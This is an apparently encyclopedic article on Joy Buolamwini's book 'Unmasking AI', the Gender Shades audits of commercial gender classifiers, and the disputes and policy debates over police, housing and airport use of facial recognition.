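# Joy Buolamwini's "Unmasking AI" and the case for harms-focused AI accountability

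## What the book says, its central terms and its reviews

Random House published *Unmasking AI: My Mission to Protect What Is Human in a World of Machines*, by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, on 31 October 2023. The book is part memoir and part argument that artificial intelligence already harms people, often along lines of race, sex and disability, and that those who build and use it should have to answer for the harm. Buolamwini is best known for Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph, and for founding the Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit that campaigns for people harmed by AI systems.

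### From a robot to the League

Buolamwini (2023) tells her story in *Unmasking AI* in five parts, whose titles reflect her change of mind. She is an "idealistic immigrant" in the first and a "curious critic" in the second, then a researcher, then a poet. Her parents came from Ghana. Her mother painted, and her father used computers to design drugs. At about nine, she saw a television programme about Kismet, an MIT robot with a movable face, and decided to become a robotics engineer.

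The book is famous for the white mask episode, but software had already failed to detect Buolamwini's face at least twice. Around 2011, as an undergraduate at Georgia Tech, she was programming a robot called Simon to play peekaboo, and its software did not detect her. She told the podcast Design Matters that she first suspected her own code, then finished the assignment by having a pale, red-haired roommate stand in for her. Later, a robot at a Hong Kong science park also failed to detect her face. Brian Merchant recounts in his Los Angeles Times column *She set out to build robots. She ended up exposing big tech* (2023) that she compared notes with the team there and found that both robots ran on the same code libraries. This matters because programmers rarely write face detection from scratch, so a weakness in one popular library turns up in every product that uses it.

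Both times she blamed the trouble on the technology being new. Then in 2015, as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, she built the Aspire Mirror, a sheet of half-silvered glass designed to show the user another face, such as the tennis player Serena Williams's, that moved as the user moved. The mirror depended on face-tracking software, which tracked her poorly until she put on a white mask. In the Ford Foundation's film *Fighting the "coded gaze"*, she recalls that the software "had a hard time" with her face and was "flawless" with the mask, though most retellings say it couldn't detect her at all without the mask.

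Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016, according to The Diaspora Times (2026), and held up a shield with its logo in a TED talk that year. A passage that Michael Belfiore quotes on his blog describes the idea as a network of people from different backgrounds who would find out "what ailed artificial intelligence". She compares the league's work to reporting potholes, where nobody tells the driver who complains to stop using roads or to fill the hole, because public bodies exist to do that.

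Buolamwini was slow to accept the political side of her work, and she wanted measurements before she made accusations. She got them in Gender Shades, a study in which she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru found that commercial systems made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. The later chapters describe how she turned the result into a poem, helped tenants in Brooklyn understand the risks of face recognition in their building, testified before Congress, appeared in the documentary *Coded Bias* and joined a roundtable on AI with President Biden.

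Buolamwini's subject widened from bias to harm. Better training data might make a system more accurate, but, as she told Design Matters, "accurate systems can be abused". Collecting the data can also do harm. Publishers Weekly's review of *Unmasking AI* (2023) highlights her account of a China-based start-up that set out to collect photographs of Zimbabweans' faces for AI datasets. She calls this "data colonialism", in which the people photographed supply the raw material and foreign companies keep the profit.

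### The coded gaze and the excoded

The "coded gaze" is Buolamwini's name for the "priorities, preferences, and prejudices" that people with the power to shape a technology build into it. She modelled the phrase on "male gaze" and "white gaze", which are also terms about power. The coded gaze does not require malice, since a team that tests its software only on its own members builds in a preference without deciding to.

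Buolamwini shows how this happens with a government face dataset called IJB-A, in a chapter that MIT Sloan's *Unmasking the bias in facial recognition algorithms* reprints in part. The researchers who assembled it wanted the widest geographic diversity of any face dataset, and they chose public figures to limit privacy problems. But men held 76.7% of parliamentary seats on average when she did her research, so a collection drawn largely from politicians starts out mostly male. Politicians with more media coverage also have more pictures online, which she argues favours the lighter-skinned. If the collectors also use face-detection software to sort the images, they lose more dark faces, because the software fails on them more often. Each choice is defensible on its own, but the finished dataset was more than 80% lighter-skinned, and developers whose systems scored well on it believed they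 had made progress on faces in general.

She calls such traces of social inequality in data "power shadows", and she does not think representative data removes them. Amazon once trained a résumé-screening model on the records of people it had already hired. Those records described the company's past hiring accurately, and the model learned to reject résumés that contained the word "women" or named a women's college. The engineers could not remove the bias, and Amazon did not adopt the system.

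The meaning of "the coded gaze" varies a little between sources. In the book's definition, it belongs to the people with power. In Buolamwini's doctoral thesis, it means the ways harm is embedded in a system, and the publisher's description uses it for the evidence of that harm. Evidence for one of these senses may not be enough for another. A gap in error rates shows that a product works worse for some people than for others, but tracing the gap to its makers' priorities takes further evidence about how they built it, such as she provides for IJB-A.

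"Excoded" is Buolamwini's word for people whom AI systems harm or put at risk. Nabiha Syed (2023), in *'Unmasking AI' and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, discusses an example from the book. A Canadian start-up built a system to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease from speech recordings and trained it on Canadians whose first language was English. When the company tested the system on Canadians whose first language was French, it labelled some of them as having the disease. Nobody had intended to exclude them, and a patient given such a result would have had no way of knowing that their accent had caused it.

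In the same interview, Buolamwini applies the word to Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant, to workers in threatened professions, and to the actor Tom Hanks, whose likeness someone faked for an advertisement. She says anyone can be excoded. That breadth helps a movement by giving very different people a common cause. It also makes the word a poor measure of harm, because it covers both a wrongful arrest and a faked likeness without a way to rank them.

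### Two kinds of audit

Buolamwini's thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), sets out two ways of exposing such failures. In an algorithmic audit, the investigator tests a system from outside by feeding it chosen inputs, such as photographs of people whose skin tone and gender she has already recorded, and comparing its errors across groups. This can show that discrimination is systematic. But Buolamwini objects that the resulting numbers lack context and do not show how the errors harm anyone, so publishing the numbers does not necessarily move those who could fix the problems.

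An evocative audit shows a person experiencing a system's error. Its essential part is what Buolamwini calls a counter-demo, a demonstration that lets other people witness the failure. In the simplest example, the audience watches her sit in front of a camera, first barefaced and then in a white mask, and sees the software respond only to the mask. Viewers can understand the failure, and why it is insulting, without statistics.

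The mask episode is weak evidence, though. Testing one face on one program gives no error rate and cannot separate the effect of skin tone from that of the lighting or the camera. Publishers Weekly took the mask to reveal that the program worked only for light-skinned faces, which a single test could not establish. Buolamwini was more careful, telling Merchant that as a scientist she could not declare the technology racist based only on her own experience, and that she wanted "a rigorous evaluation".

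The evocative audit that her thesis examines at length is a later work, "AI, Ain't I A Woman?", a spoken-word poem built on tests of commercial systems. A University of Oxford profile, *Dr Joy Buolamwini*, lists Oprah Winfrey, Serena Williams and Michelle Obama among the women whom those systems misclassified. In an interview carried by WHYY, *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, she says that she held back from such work until the Gender Shades paper was out because she feared people would think it a gimmick. Waiting was sensible, because critics could say that a poem about a few famous women used only the worst cases, and by then she had a published study to answer them. EU defence ministers later watched the poem before a discussion of lethal autonomous weapons.

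### Detecting, classifying, verifying and identifying a face

The book's story involves four different tasks for software that handles faces, and an error means something different in each. News reports tend to call all such software "facial recognition".

| Task | Question | Typical error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Is there a face in this image, and where? | The software finds no face | Simon the robot; the Aspire Mirror |
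| Gender classification | Is this face female or male? | The software gives the wrong label | Gender Shades |
| Face verification (one-to-one) | Do these two images show the same person? | A false match, or a missed one | Unlocking a phone |
| Face identification (one-to-many) | Which person in this database is this? | A false match, or a missed one | A police search of mugshots |

Detection comes first, because software must find a face before it can do anything else with it. Classification labels a face without establishing whose it is. Only verification and identification compare faces, so only they can produce a false match. In *An Autobiographical Journey Through AI*, the statistician Sharon Lohr defines a false match as one in which the algorithm reports that two different people's faces belong to the same person.

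A face recognition program that is adequate for unlocking phones can be dangerous when police use it to search a database, because the expected number of false matches is the error rate multiplied by the size of the database. Suppose a program wrongly matches strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A thief who holds a stolen phone up to his own face gets one comparison, so he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of unlocking it. If police run a suspect's picture against a million photographs, about ten innocent people will come up as matches on average.

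Even sympathetic writers confuse these tasks. Gender Shades tested gender classification systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Face++, but Merchant describes it as a test of facial recognition systems from Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook that failed to identify women correctly. The confusion matters for Buolamwini's argument because errors in these tasks can cause opposite harms. Failed detection can shut a person out of a service, while a false match can draw them into a police investigation. Neither the mask incident nor Gender Shades measured how often false matches do this.

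### How reviewers judged the book

The trade press reviewed the book warmly. Publishers Weekly called it "part memoir, part polemic", ranked Buolamwini among the sharpest critics of AI and made no criticisms. *Booklist* gave it a starred review, which the reviewer reposted as John the Librarian (2023) in *Book Review*. He praised the step-by-step account of how bias enters AI and placed the book alongside two earlier warnings, Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* and Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*. Kirkus Reviews admired the science and the cause but found the prose "not always inspiring". These one-paragraph reviews were written to help booksellers and librarians choose stock, and none of them tests her claims.

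In his Los Angeles Times column, Merchant calls the book a "compelling, digestible guide". The column is closer to a profile than a review, and the newspaper was about to host Buolamwini at its book club, with Merchant taking part. Eliza Strickland, in *Why AI should move slow and fix things* for the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, found the life story interesting and the book useful to working researchers as a reminder that default settings are not neutral and that benchmarks may measure the wrong thing.

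Lohr's review is the most substantial by a specialist. She found that Buolamwini explains the methods through suspenseful episodes from her own life, though she had expected something dry and "somewhat somnifacient". She also enjoyed the history, including the story of the "Shirley card", a picture of a white woman that film laboratories used to calibrate colour. By Buolamwini's account, the laboratories corrected their treatment of dark tones only after furniture and chocolate companies complained about how browns came out. Lohr found her own profession, statistics, missing from the book. Linear regression, which Legendre described in 1805, already predicts an outcome from a set of inputs. Statisticians have long taught students not to apply a model to people unlike those in the sample, so Lohr was not surprised that software developed mostly on white men did worse on everybody else. Her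 point does not refute Buolamwini's findings, but it makes them look less like a discovery about AI and more like the result of neglecting an old rule.

Angela Nguyen reviewed *Unmasking AI* in a Stanford journal, writing as an undergraduate deciding how to work in the industry. She most likes the passages where Buolamwini shows her reasoning, such as when Buolamwini asks whether her own use of strangers' faces for research was any different from Facebook's. Nguyen's only real disagreement with the book is about existential risk, because she thinks work on long-term dangers is compatible with work on present harms.

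None of these reviewers asks how well the argument applies to generative AI, the systems that write text and make images, although these systems were widely covered in the news when the book came out. Buolamwini did discuss them in interviews. She told WHYY about a test of the image generator Stable Diffusion in which requests for people in well-paid jobs mostly produced lighter-skinned men, and requests for drug dealers or terrorists typically produced darker-skinned men. She spoke to Syed about cloned voices and about artists whose work companies had used without permission or pay. An auditor can mark a gender classifier right or wrong on every photograph, but a request for a picture of a terrorist has no correct answer, so the auditor must first decide what a fair set of pictures would look like.

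## The Gender Shades audit of face-analysis software

For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial gender classifiers in April and May 2017, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They compared the classifiers' error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

### Building a fairer test

Developers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild, long a standard benchmark for face recognition, was about 77.5% male and 83.5% white. One system scored 97.35% on it, but its developers did not break that score down by race or sex, so its accuracy on black women was unknown. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the faces in two other collections. IJB-A, a government dataset, was 79.6% lighter-skinned by their count, slightly below the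 figure in the book. Adience, a benchmark for gender and age classification, was 86.2% lighter-skinned. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

Failures on a group that small barely change an average. IBM's classifier had an overall error rate of 12.1% on the new portraits, but the same group error rates would have produced an overall rate of about 5% on a collection with IJB-A's mix of people. Earlier checks had missed the problem for a different reason. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face software, had used country of origin to look for ethnic differences in gender classification, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

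Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. They wanted nearly equal numbers of women and men, and skin tones from both ends of the range, so they chose countries using an international ranking of parliaments by their share of women. They picked Rwanda, which ranked first in the world, and Senegal and South Africa, the next-highest African countries. They also picked Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which ranked high and had mostly lighter-skinned members. Parliamentarians' portraits were also available online under permissive government licences. Because the portraits have steady lighting and show people facing the camera, they are easy for software to analyse, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs.

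Buolamwini and Gebru sorted people by skin type because race is a poor guide to what a camera records. Americans who identify as black have many different skin tones, and racial categories vary between countries and change over time. Default camera settings also tend to expose lighter skin better, so skin tone itself could plausibly cause errors. They labeled the photographs using the Fitzpatrick scale, on which dermatologists grade skin from Type I, the lightest, to Type VI, the darkest. The scale is coarse at the dark end, since three of its six types can apply to people whom others see as white. They counted Types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, so misjudging a photograph by one type would matter only between Types III and IV.

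Three people, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a surgical dermatologist gave the definitive skin types. The gender labels were based on names, titles and appearance. Gender Shades used only two gender labels because the products returned only two, and it acknowledged that this leaves out much of how people identify. None of the companies documented whether its software classified sex or gender identity.

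### What the first audit found

All three classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women.

| Group (share of the benchmark) | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women (21.3%) | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men (25.0%) | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women (23.3%) | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men (30.3%) | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
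| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's overall rate is the average of its four group rates, each weighted by the group's share of the benchmark:

(0.213 × 34.7) + (0.250 × 12.0) + (0.233 × 7.1) + (0.303 × 0.3) = 7.39 + 3.00 + 1.65 + 0.09 ≈ 12.1

Darker-skinned women account for 7.39 points of IBM's 12.1% error rate, or about 61% of the errors, although they are about a fifth of the people tested. IBM's software mislabelled roughly 94 of 270 darker-skinned women and about one of 385 lighter-skinned men. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the people tested also reproduces Microsoft's overall rate of 6.3%. For Face++, this calculation gives about 9.2% instead of the published 10.0%. The reason is not clear from the paper, but the difference is far too small to affect the pattern.

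One of the headings in the original "Gender Shades" results table is misleading. The table gives results as "PPV", or positive predictive value, which normally means the share of faces labelled female that really are women. The numbers are in fact the share of each group that the software classified correctly. For example, Microsoft's software labelled 89.3% of the women correctly and 2.6% of the men wrongly, so about 96.5% of the faces it called female were women. The table lists that 96.5% as the "true positive rate", so "Gender Shades" seems to have swapped the two labels. The error rates still mean what a reader would expect.

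The Face++ results show why the authors crossed skin type with gender. Its software was slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone does not explain its failures, and neither does being a woman, since it made about six times as many errors on darker-skinned women as on lighter-skinned ones. The figures for the darkest skin were worse still. Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a House committee that error rates for women with the skin types associated with blackness went as high as 47%, when a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time. (The testimony also puts the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men at 0.08%, but the paper has 0.8%.)

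Almost all the darker-skinned people were in African parliaments and almost all the lighter-skinned people were in European ones. The European portraits tended to be sharper, so image quality might have caused the errors. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits matched the European ones in resolution and whose parliament had the widest spread of skin types. In this group, Microsoft's classifier got 23.8% of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no other mistakes. Face++ had an error rate of 36.0% for darker-skinned women and IBM had 33.1%, and neither exceeded 5.7% for any other group.

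This is good evidence against image quality as the main explanation, although the comparison groups are small. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, and a classifier with a true error rate of several percent could easily get all 27 right by chance. The check also does not identify the actual cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that dark skin may go along with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the companies' training photographs. They could not find out because the companies did not disclose their training data.

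### Telling the companies and testing again

Buolamwini and Gebru borrowed their way of publishing from computer security, where a researcher who finds a hole in a program usually tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then goes public. For discriminatory errors, this practice is called coordinated bias disclosure. On 19 December 2017 Microsoft, IBM and Face++ each received the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru presented the paper at a conference two weeks later. Gebru was at Microsoft Research when the paper came out, and Microsoft's classifier did best, but all three classifiers were tested on the same photographs and labels.

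IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, then a researcher at the University of Toronto, ran the benchmark again on 21 August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon, because it was selling its Rekognition software to police, and Kairos, a small firm whose chief executive had responded publicly to Gender Shades. The error gap is the difference, in percentage points, between a product's error rates for its worst-served and best-served groups.

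| Company | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66%, lower than IBM's or Face++'s in 2017. But its software made no errors on lighter-skinned men and misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women. The three companies from the first audit had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Their overall error rates fell too, so they had not achieved this by doing worse on everyone else. The speed of the improvement weakens the excuse that dark skin is simply hard to photograph.

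The audit probably contributed to the improvement, since Microsoft and IBM both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. But Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, told MIT News in February 2018 that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that it was not specifically a response to the paper. That puts the start of IBM's work in mid-2017, well before the disclosure. Amazon and Kairos are also an imperfect comparison group because nobody had measured them in 2017, so they may have been improving just as quickly from a worse start.

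IBM also ran its own copy of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, where Buolamwini and Raji found 16.97%. IBM counted only answers to which its software gave a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors counted every answer. Suppose the software gets 17 of 100 women wrong, and 40 of the 100 answers, including 15 of the mistakes, fall below the threshold. That leaves two mistakes in 60 answers, an error rate of about 3%. A developer who can send the other 40 photographs to a person may reasonably care more about the lower rate. But the first audit had found that IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold would tend to leave more of them without an answer, which is also unequal service.

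### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the results the day after they came out. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon Web Services, argued that the auditors had tested the wrong feature. Police looking for a suspect, he said, would use Rekognition's face matching, which relies on different technology and training data from its gender classification. He also complained that the auditors had not stated their confidence threshold and had tested a version Amazon replaced in November 2018.

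Wood cited two of Amazon's own tests. The company had classified the gender of more than 12,000 faces from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. It had also searched for parliamentarians' portraits among a million other faces and found no false matches at a 99% threshold.

*Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, defended Amazon, mostly by criticizing newspaper coverage. It argued that police have no use for software that guesses the gender of people they meet, so the study did not support headlines about police surveillance. It also cited IBM's 3.46% as a correction to the first audit's 16.97%, but that figure came from the second audit; the first had found 34.7%.

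Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarises Buolamwini's reply to Amazon. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, that police can use a gender label to narrow a search, and that software can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. She asked how many customers had moved to the new version, since some would still be running the old one. She also said Amazon had not described its test photographs well enough for anyone to judge the result. A group of researchers, including a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud business, backed her in an open letter. According to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*, they wrote that Amazon's posts "misrepresented the technical details".

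Amazon was right that guessing gender and matching faces are different tasks. A 31% error rate in guessing gender does not mean that Rekognition would match 31% of black women to the wrong mugshot, though readers of the headlines could easily have thought it did. Amazon's argument about thresholds is much weaker, because it depends on customers following the manual. The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon, which used Rekognition, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later added that it used the results only as leads. The default threshold was 80%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, so Amazon's perfect score at 99% is little evidence of how the product behaved for customers who left the settings alone.

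The dispute over terminology has lasted longer than the product versions involved. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* still found no universally accepted definition of the term.

### How far the finding reaches

The improvement is certain only for one set of photographs. The auditors had not given the benchmark to any company when they ran the second test, but the paper explained how to rebuild it from public websites, and IBM did so. A company could have tuned its product to those faces, or to similar portraits, without getting much better at others. The auditors recognised this and called for a test on a different balanced collection. The original test is now harder to repeat because the Algorithmic Justice League has stopped sharing the portraits. The League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* explains that European privacy law protects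 many of them, so it has released the companies' original answers instead.

Collecting better test data can also put the people in it at risk. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), including Buolamwini, warned that a well-meant audit can harm the people it should protect, especially when it uses data as sensitive as faces.

Buolamwini and Gebru left to later work the question of whether software also performs worse for the same groups when it matches faces. A December 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms found that most worked better for some demographic groups than for others. In one-to-one verification, many produced between 10 and 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. This supported Buolamwini's suspicion about face recognition much more directly than her own audits could. But the differences depended heavily on the product. According to the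 part of NIST's summary reproduced in Explore AI Ethics (2019), some developers had submitted highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false matches between groups.

Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. On NIST's test with good frontal photographs, error rates fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. The gaps between groups have been more persistent. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, updated in March 2025, sets each algorithm to produce about one false match in 33,000 comparisons overall, then compares groups. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best-performing algorithm falsely matched Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and West African women over 65 about once in 50. Across the ten best algorithms, false matches were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6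 times as common for women as for men. Differences in missed matches were much smaller.

The largest ratios should be read with caution, because narrow groups such as West African women over 65 supply less data, and dividing one noisy rate by another adds more noise. Some countries may also have more visa photographs filed under the wrong name, which the test would count as false matches. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that in practice his firm sees a ratio of about 1.5 between racial groups. But bad photography probably doesn't explain most of the gap. NIST says that poor lighting mainly causes missed matches, while false matches occur even with pristine images, because an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups than from others. Too few faces from a group in the training data can cause this. NIST keeps its test photographs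 private, so companies can't easily fit their products to them as they could with the photographs of parliamentarians.

Database searches show the same unevenness. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes an algorithm that produced about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for European women. The database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more chances to err, but far fewer than 200 times as many. Another algorithm produced 19 times as many false alarms for West African women, the smallest group in the database. A third kept every group's false alarm rate within three times the rate for Eastern European women.

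Skin tone alone doesn't easily explain the result for East Asian women. Biometric Update's *Fairness in facial recognition hinges on mix of factors including cultural norms*, from August 2025, quotes a research review that found no consensus that skin tone is the main cause of the gaps in face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru were careful about this in 2018, though popular accounts of their work often aren't.

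Companies can narrow the gaps. The federation compared successive products from leading developers and found that some had reduced the ratio of error rates between groups within two or three years, while at others it had stayed the same or grown. The ratio matters more in some uses than in others. If software errs once in a billion attempts for one group and twice in a billion for another, hardly anyone will notice. But police often search with blurred stills from security cameras, where errors are far more common. NIST's demographic tests use visa and border photographs, and nobody has a large collection of surveillance images with the known identities and demographic labels needed to measure the gap.

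## The campaign over facial recognition in policing, housing and airports

Buolamwini first tried to persuade companies to restrain themselves. In late 2018 the Algorithmic Justice League and a privacy centre at Georgetown Law launched the Safe Face Pledge, whose signatories promised to address bias, disclose more about their products and keep face analysis out of lethal weapons. Few vendors signed, and many of the best-known refused. Buolamwini told the House oversight committee in May 2019 that vendors and police had shown they would not regulate themselves. She asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of face recognition and other face analysis until it had rules in place.

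### What she asked of Congress, and what the League asks now

On 26 June 2019 Buolamwini testified to the House science committee about AI in general. She described two kinds of harm. "Error inequity" arises when a system's mistakes fall mostly on people who are already worse off. "Exclusion overhead" is the extra time and effort some people need to get a system to accept them. Her example was Uber, which asked drivers to photograph themselves so that software could confirm their identity. One transgender driver faced more than 100 of these checks in 18 months, and had to pull over for each one. The driver would have lost more working time than other drivers even if the software had eventually accepted every photograph.

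She did not repeat the call for a moratorium in June, but the rest of her list has changed little since. The League's most detailed recent demands are in *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), a report on face scans at American airports.

| Demand | To Congress, June 2019 | On airports, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Stronger consent rules for the data that AI researchers and companies use | Scans only for travellers who opt in, with a manual check always on offer |
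| Disclosure | Records of how developers collected and labelled data, and published test results | Error rates by age, race and gender; plain signs and announcements |
| Independent audits | Continuing bias audits for any company selling AI to public agencies | Outside audits of whether the programme works, and of its effect on privacy |
| Redress | Better ways to report harm, and an accountability fund | A dedicated complaints procedure that also accepts past cases |
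| Limits on use | No ban requested | A halt to face scans at domestic checkpoints |

Buolamwini proposed a tax on large companies that deploy AI to pay for the accountability fund. She calculated that a 0.5% tax on the annual revenue of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Apple would raise $4.4 billion. She wanted public money for research because Amazon, which had attacked her audit, was by then co-sponsoring government grants for research on fairness in AI. She also asked Congress to protect researchers who test commercial systems from prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. The plan is weakest on redress, because she said the fund would help to redress harms but did not explain how an injured person would claim from it.

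### The Brooklyn tenants

The landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, a pair of rent-stabilised blocks in Brooklyn, wanted to replace the tenants' key fobs with a face recognition entry system from StoneLock. In May 2019 a legal aid group filed an objection on behalf of 134 tenants. More than 90% of the residents were people of colour, most were women, and they included children and elderly people. That month, Buolamwini told the oversight committee that the landlord had neither obtained the tenants' consent nor asked for the system's error rates on people like them. StoneLock had tried to reassure the tenants by saying that 40% of Fortune 100 companies used its technology. She replied that a system's record with office workers was weak evidence of how it would perform in these buildings.

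A missed match at the front door locks a tenant out of their home, so the tenants had good reason to ask about error rates. But they would have had reason to object even to a perfect system. Buolamwini warned that the data could pass from the landlord to police or immigration officials, and that nobody should have to give up their face "in exchange for a roof over their head". A more accurate system would make this privacy problem worse, because it would record more reliably who came home and when.

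The landlord dropped the plan in November 2019. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring landlords to get a tenant's express consent before collecting data for a keyless entry system. The law addresses the tenants' complaint about consent but sets no accuracy standard.

### Robert Williams and the other wrongful arrests

Buolamwini's evidence on policing in 2019 was uneven. She cited an American teenager who was suing Apple for $1 billion, claiming that its face recognition had marked him as a thief, but Apple denied using the technology in its shops. Her figures from South Wales were better. Police there had scanned crowds for wanted people, and 91% of the software's matches were wrong. The software could still have misidentified only a small share of passers-by, because almost nobody in a crowd is on a watchlist, so even a small error rate can produce more false matches than correct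 ones.

In June 2020 Robert Williams's case became the first widely reported example of an American arrested because of a false match. In October 2018 a thief had taken five watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through a face identification search, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams, a black man who lived in a nearby suburb. Detroit police then showed a line-up of six pictures, including his, to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had seen the theft only on video. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

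The line-up added little independent evidence to the face search match. A face search returns the people in a database who look most like the person in the picture. If the thief is not in the database, it returns innocent people who resemble him, and a witness comparing them with the same blurred video is likely to make the same mistake.

Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Detroit police may not arrest anyone based only on a face recognition result, or on a result followed by a line-up. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. The department also agreed to train its officers in the technology's risks and to review the cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

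In 2023 Buolamwini told Syed about three people, besides Williams and Porcha Woodruff, whom police had wrongly arrested after false matches. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight such arrests in the United States, and newspapers have reported more since, including that of Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025 although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. The real total is unknown, partly because police do not always tell defendants that they used the software. Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested are black. Higher false match rates for black faces could explain some of that, but so could the make-up of mugshot databases and police decisions about whom to investigate. Eight cases are too few to separate these causes.

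### The police case for keeping it

Police departments argue that face recognition only supplies leads and that detectives do the rest of the investigation. In 2019 New York's police commissioner, James O'Neill, wrote that his detectives had requested 7,024 searches the previous year, which produced possible matches in 1,851 cases and led to 998 arrests. He did not say how many of those people were guilty, or how many arrests detectives would have made anyway. Still, a ban would put these benefits at risk. The think tank ITIF (2019) also stressed the technology's benefits in a letter to the oversight committee before Buolamwini testified.

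Defenders can also point out that people are bad at recognising strangers. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to most of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. If police stopped using face recognition, they would rely more on witnesses. The technology's error rate therefore matters less than its effect on the reliability of the whole investigation, and nobody has good figures on that effect.

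Buolamwini does not trust human review of facial recognition matches. When Syed raised the worry that people defer to machines, she agreed that "humans in the last-minute loop are tokenistic at best". The Williams case supports her, since a detective and a contractor both had the chance to notice the mistake. The case also shows how to write a better check, and the Detroit settlement includes one. If other departments adopted that rule and followed it, wrongful arrests would be a much weaker argument against police use of facial recognition.

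Her other reply, made to the oversight committee, was that authoritarian governments, advertisers and personal enemies could abuse tools that analyse faces "regardless of accuracy". A government that wants a list of everyone at a protest would find accurate software more useful. This argument would still hold however much the technology improved, but the evidence for it has to come from how governments use searches that work, rather than from wrongful arrests.

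### The companies that withdrew

In June 2020 the three large American companies whose products Buolamwini had audited all limited their sales.

| Company | Decision in June 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stopped offering general-purpose face recognition and analysis software | In 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometric system that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Paused police use of Rekognition's face recognition for a year | It extended the pause indefinitely in 2021; in 2024 the US government disclosed an FBI project using Rekognition |
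| Microsoft | Refused to sell face recognition to US police until a national law governed it | In 2024 it also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition |

Buolamwini told Syed that these withdrawals were among the changes since Gender Shades. The audits probably helped, because they gave critics published evidence against named products. But they cannot explain the timing, since Gender Shades was more than two years old and Amazon had spent much of that time disputing the follow-up audit. All three companies announced the withdrawals between 8 and 11 June, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd and protests against police racism spread across the country. Civil rights groups, shareholders and employees had also been pressing Amazon since 2018.

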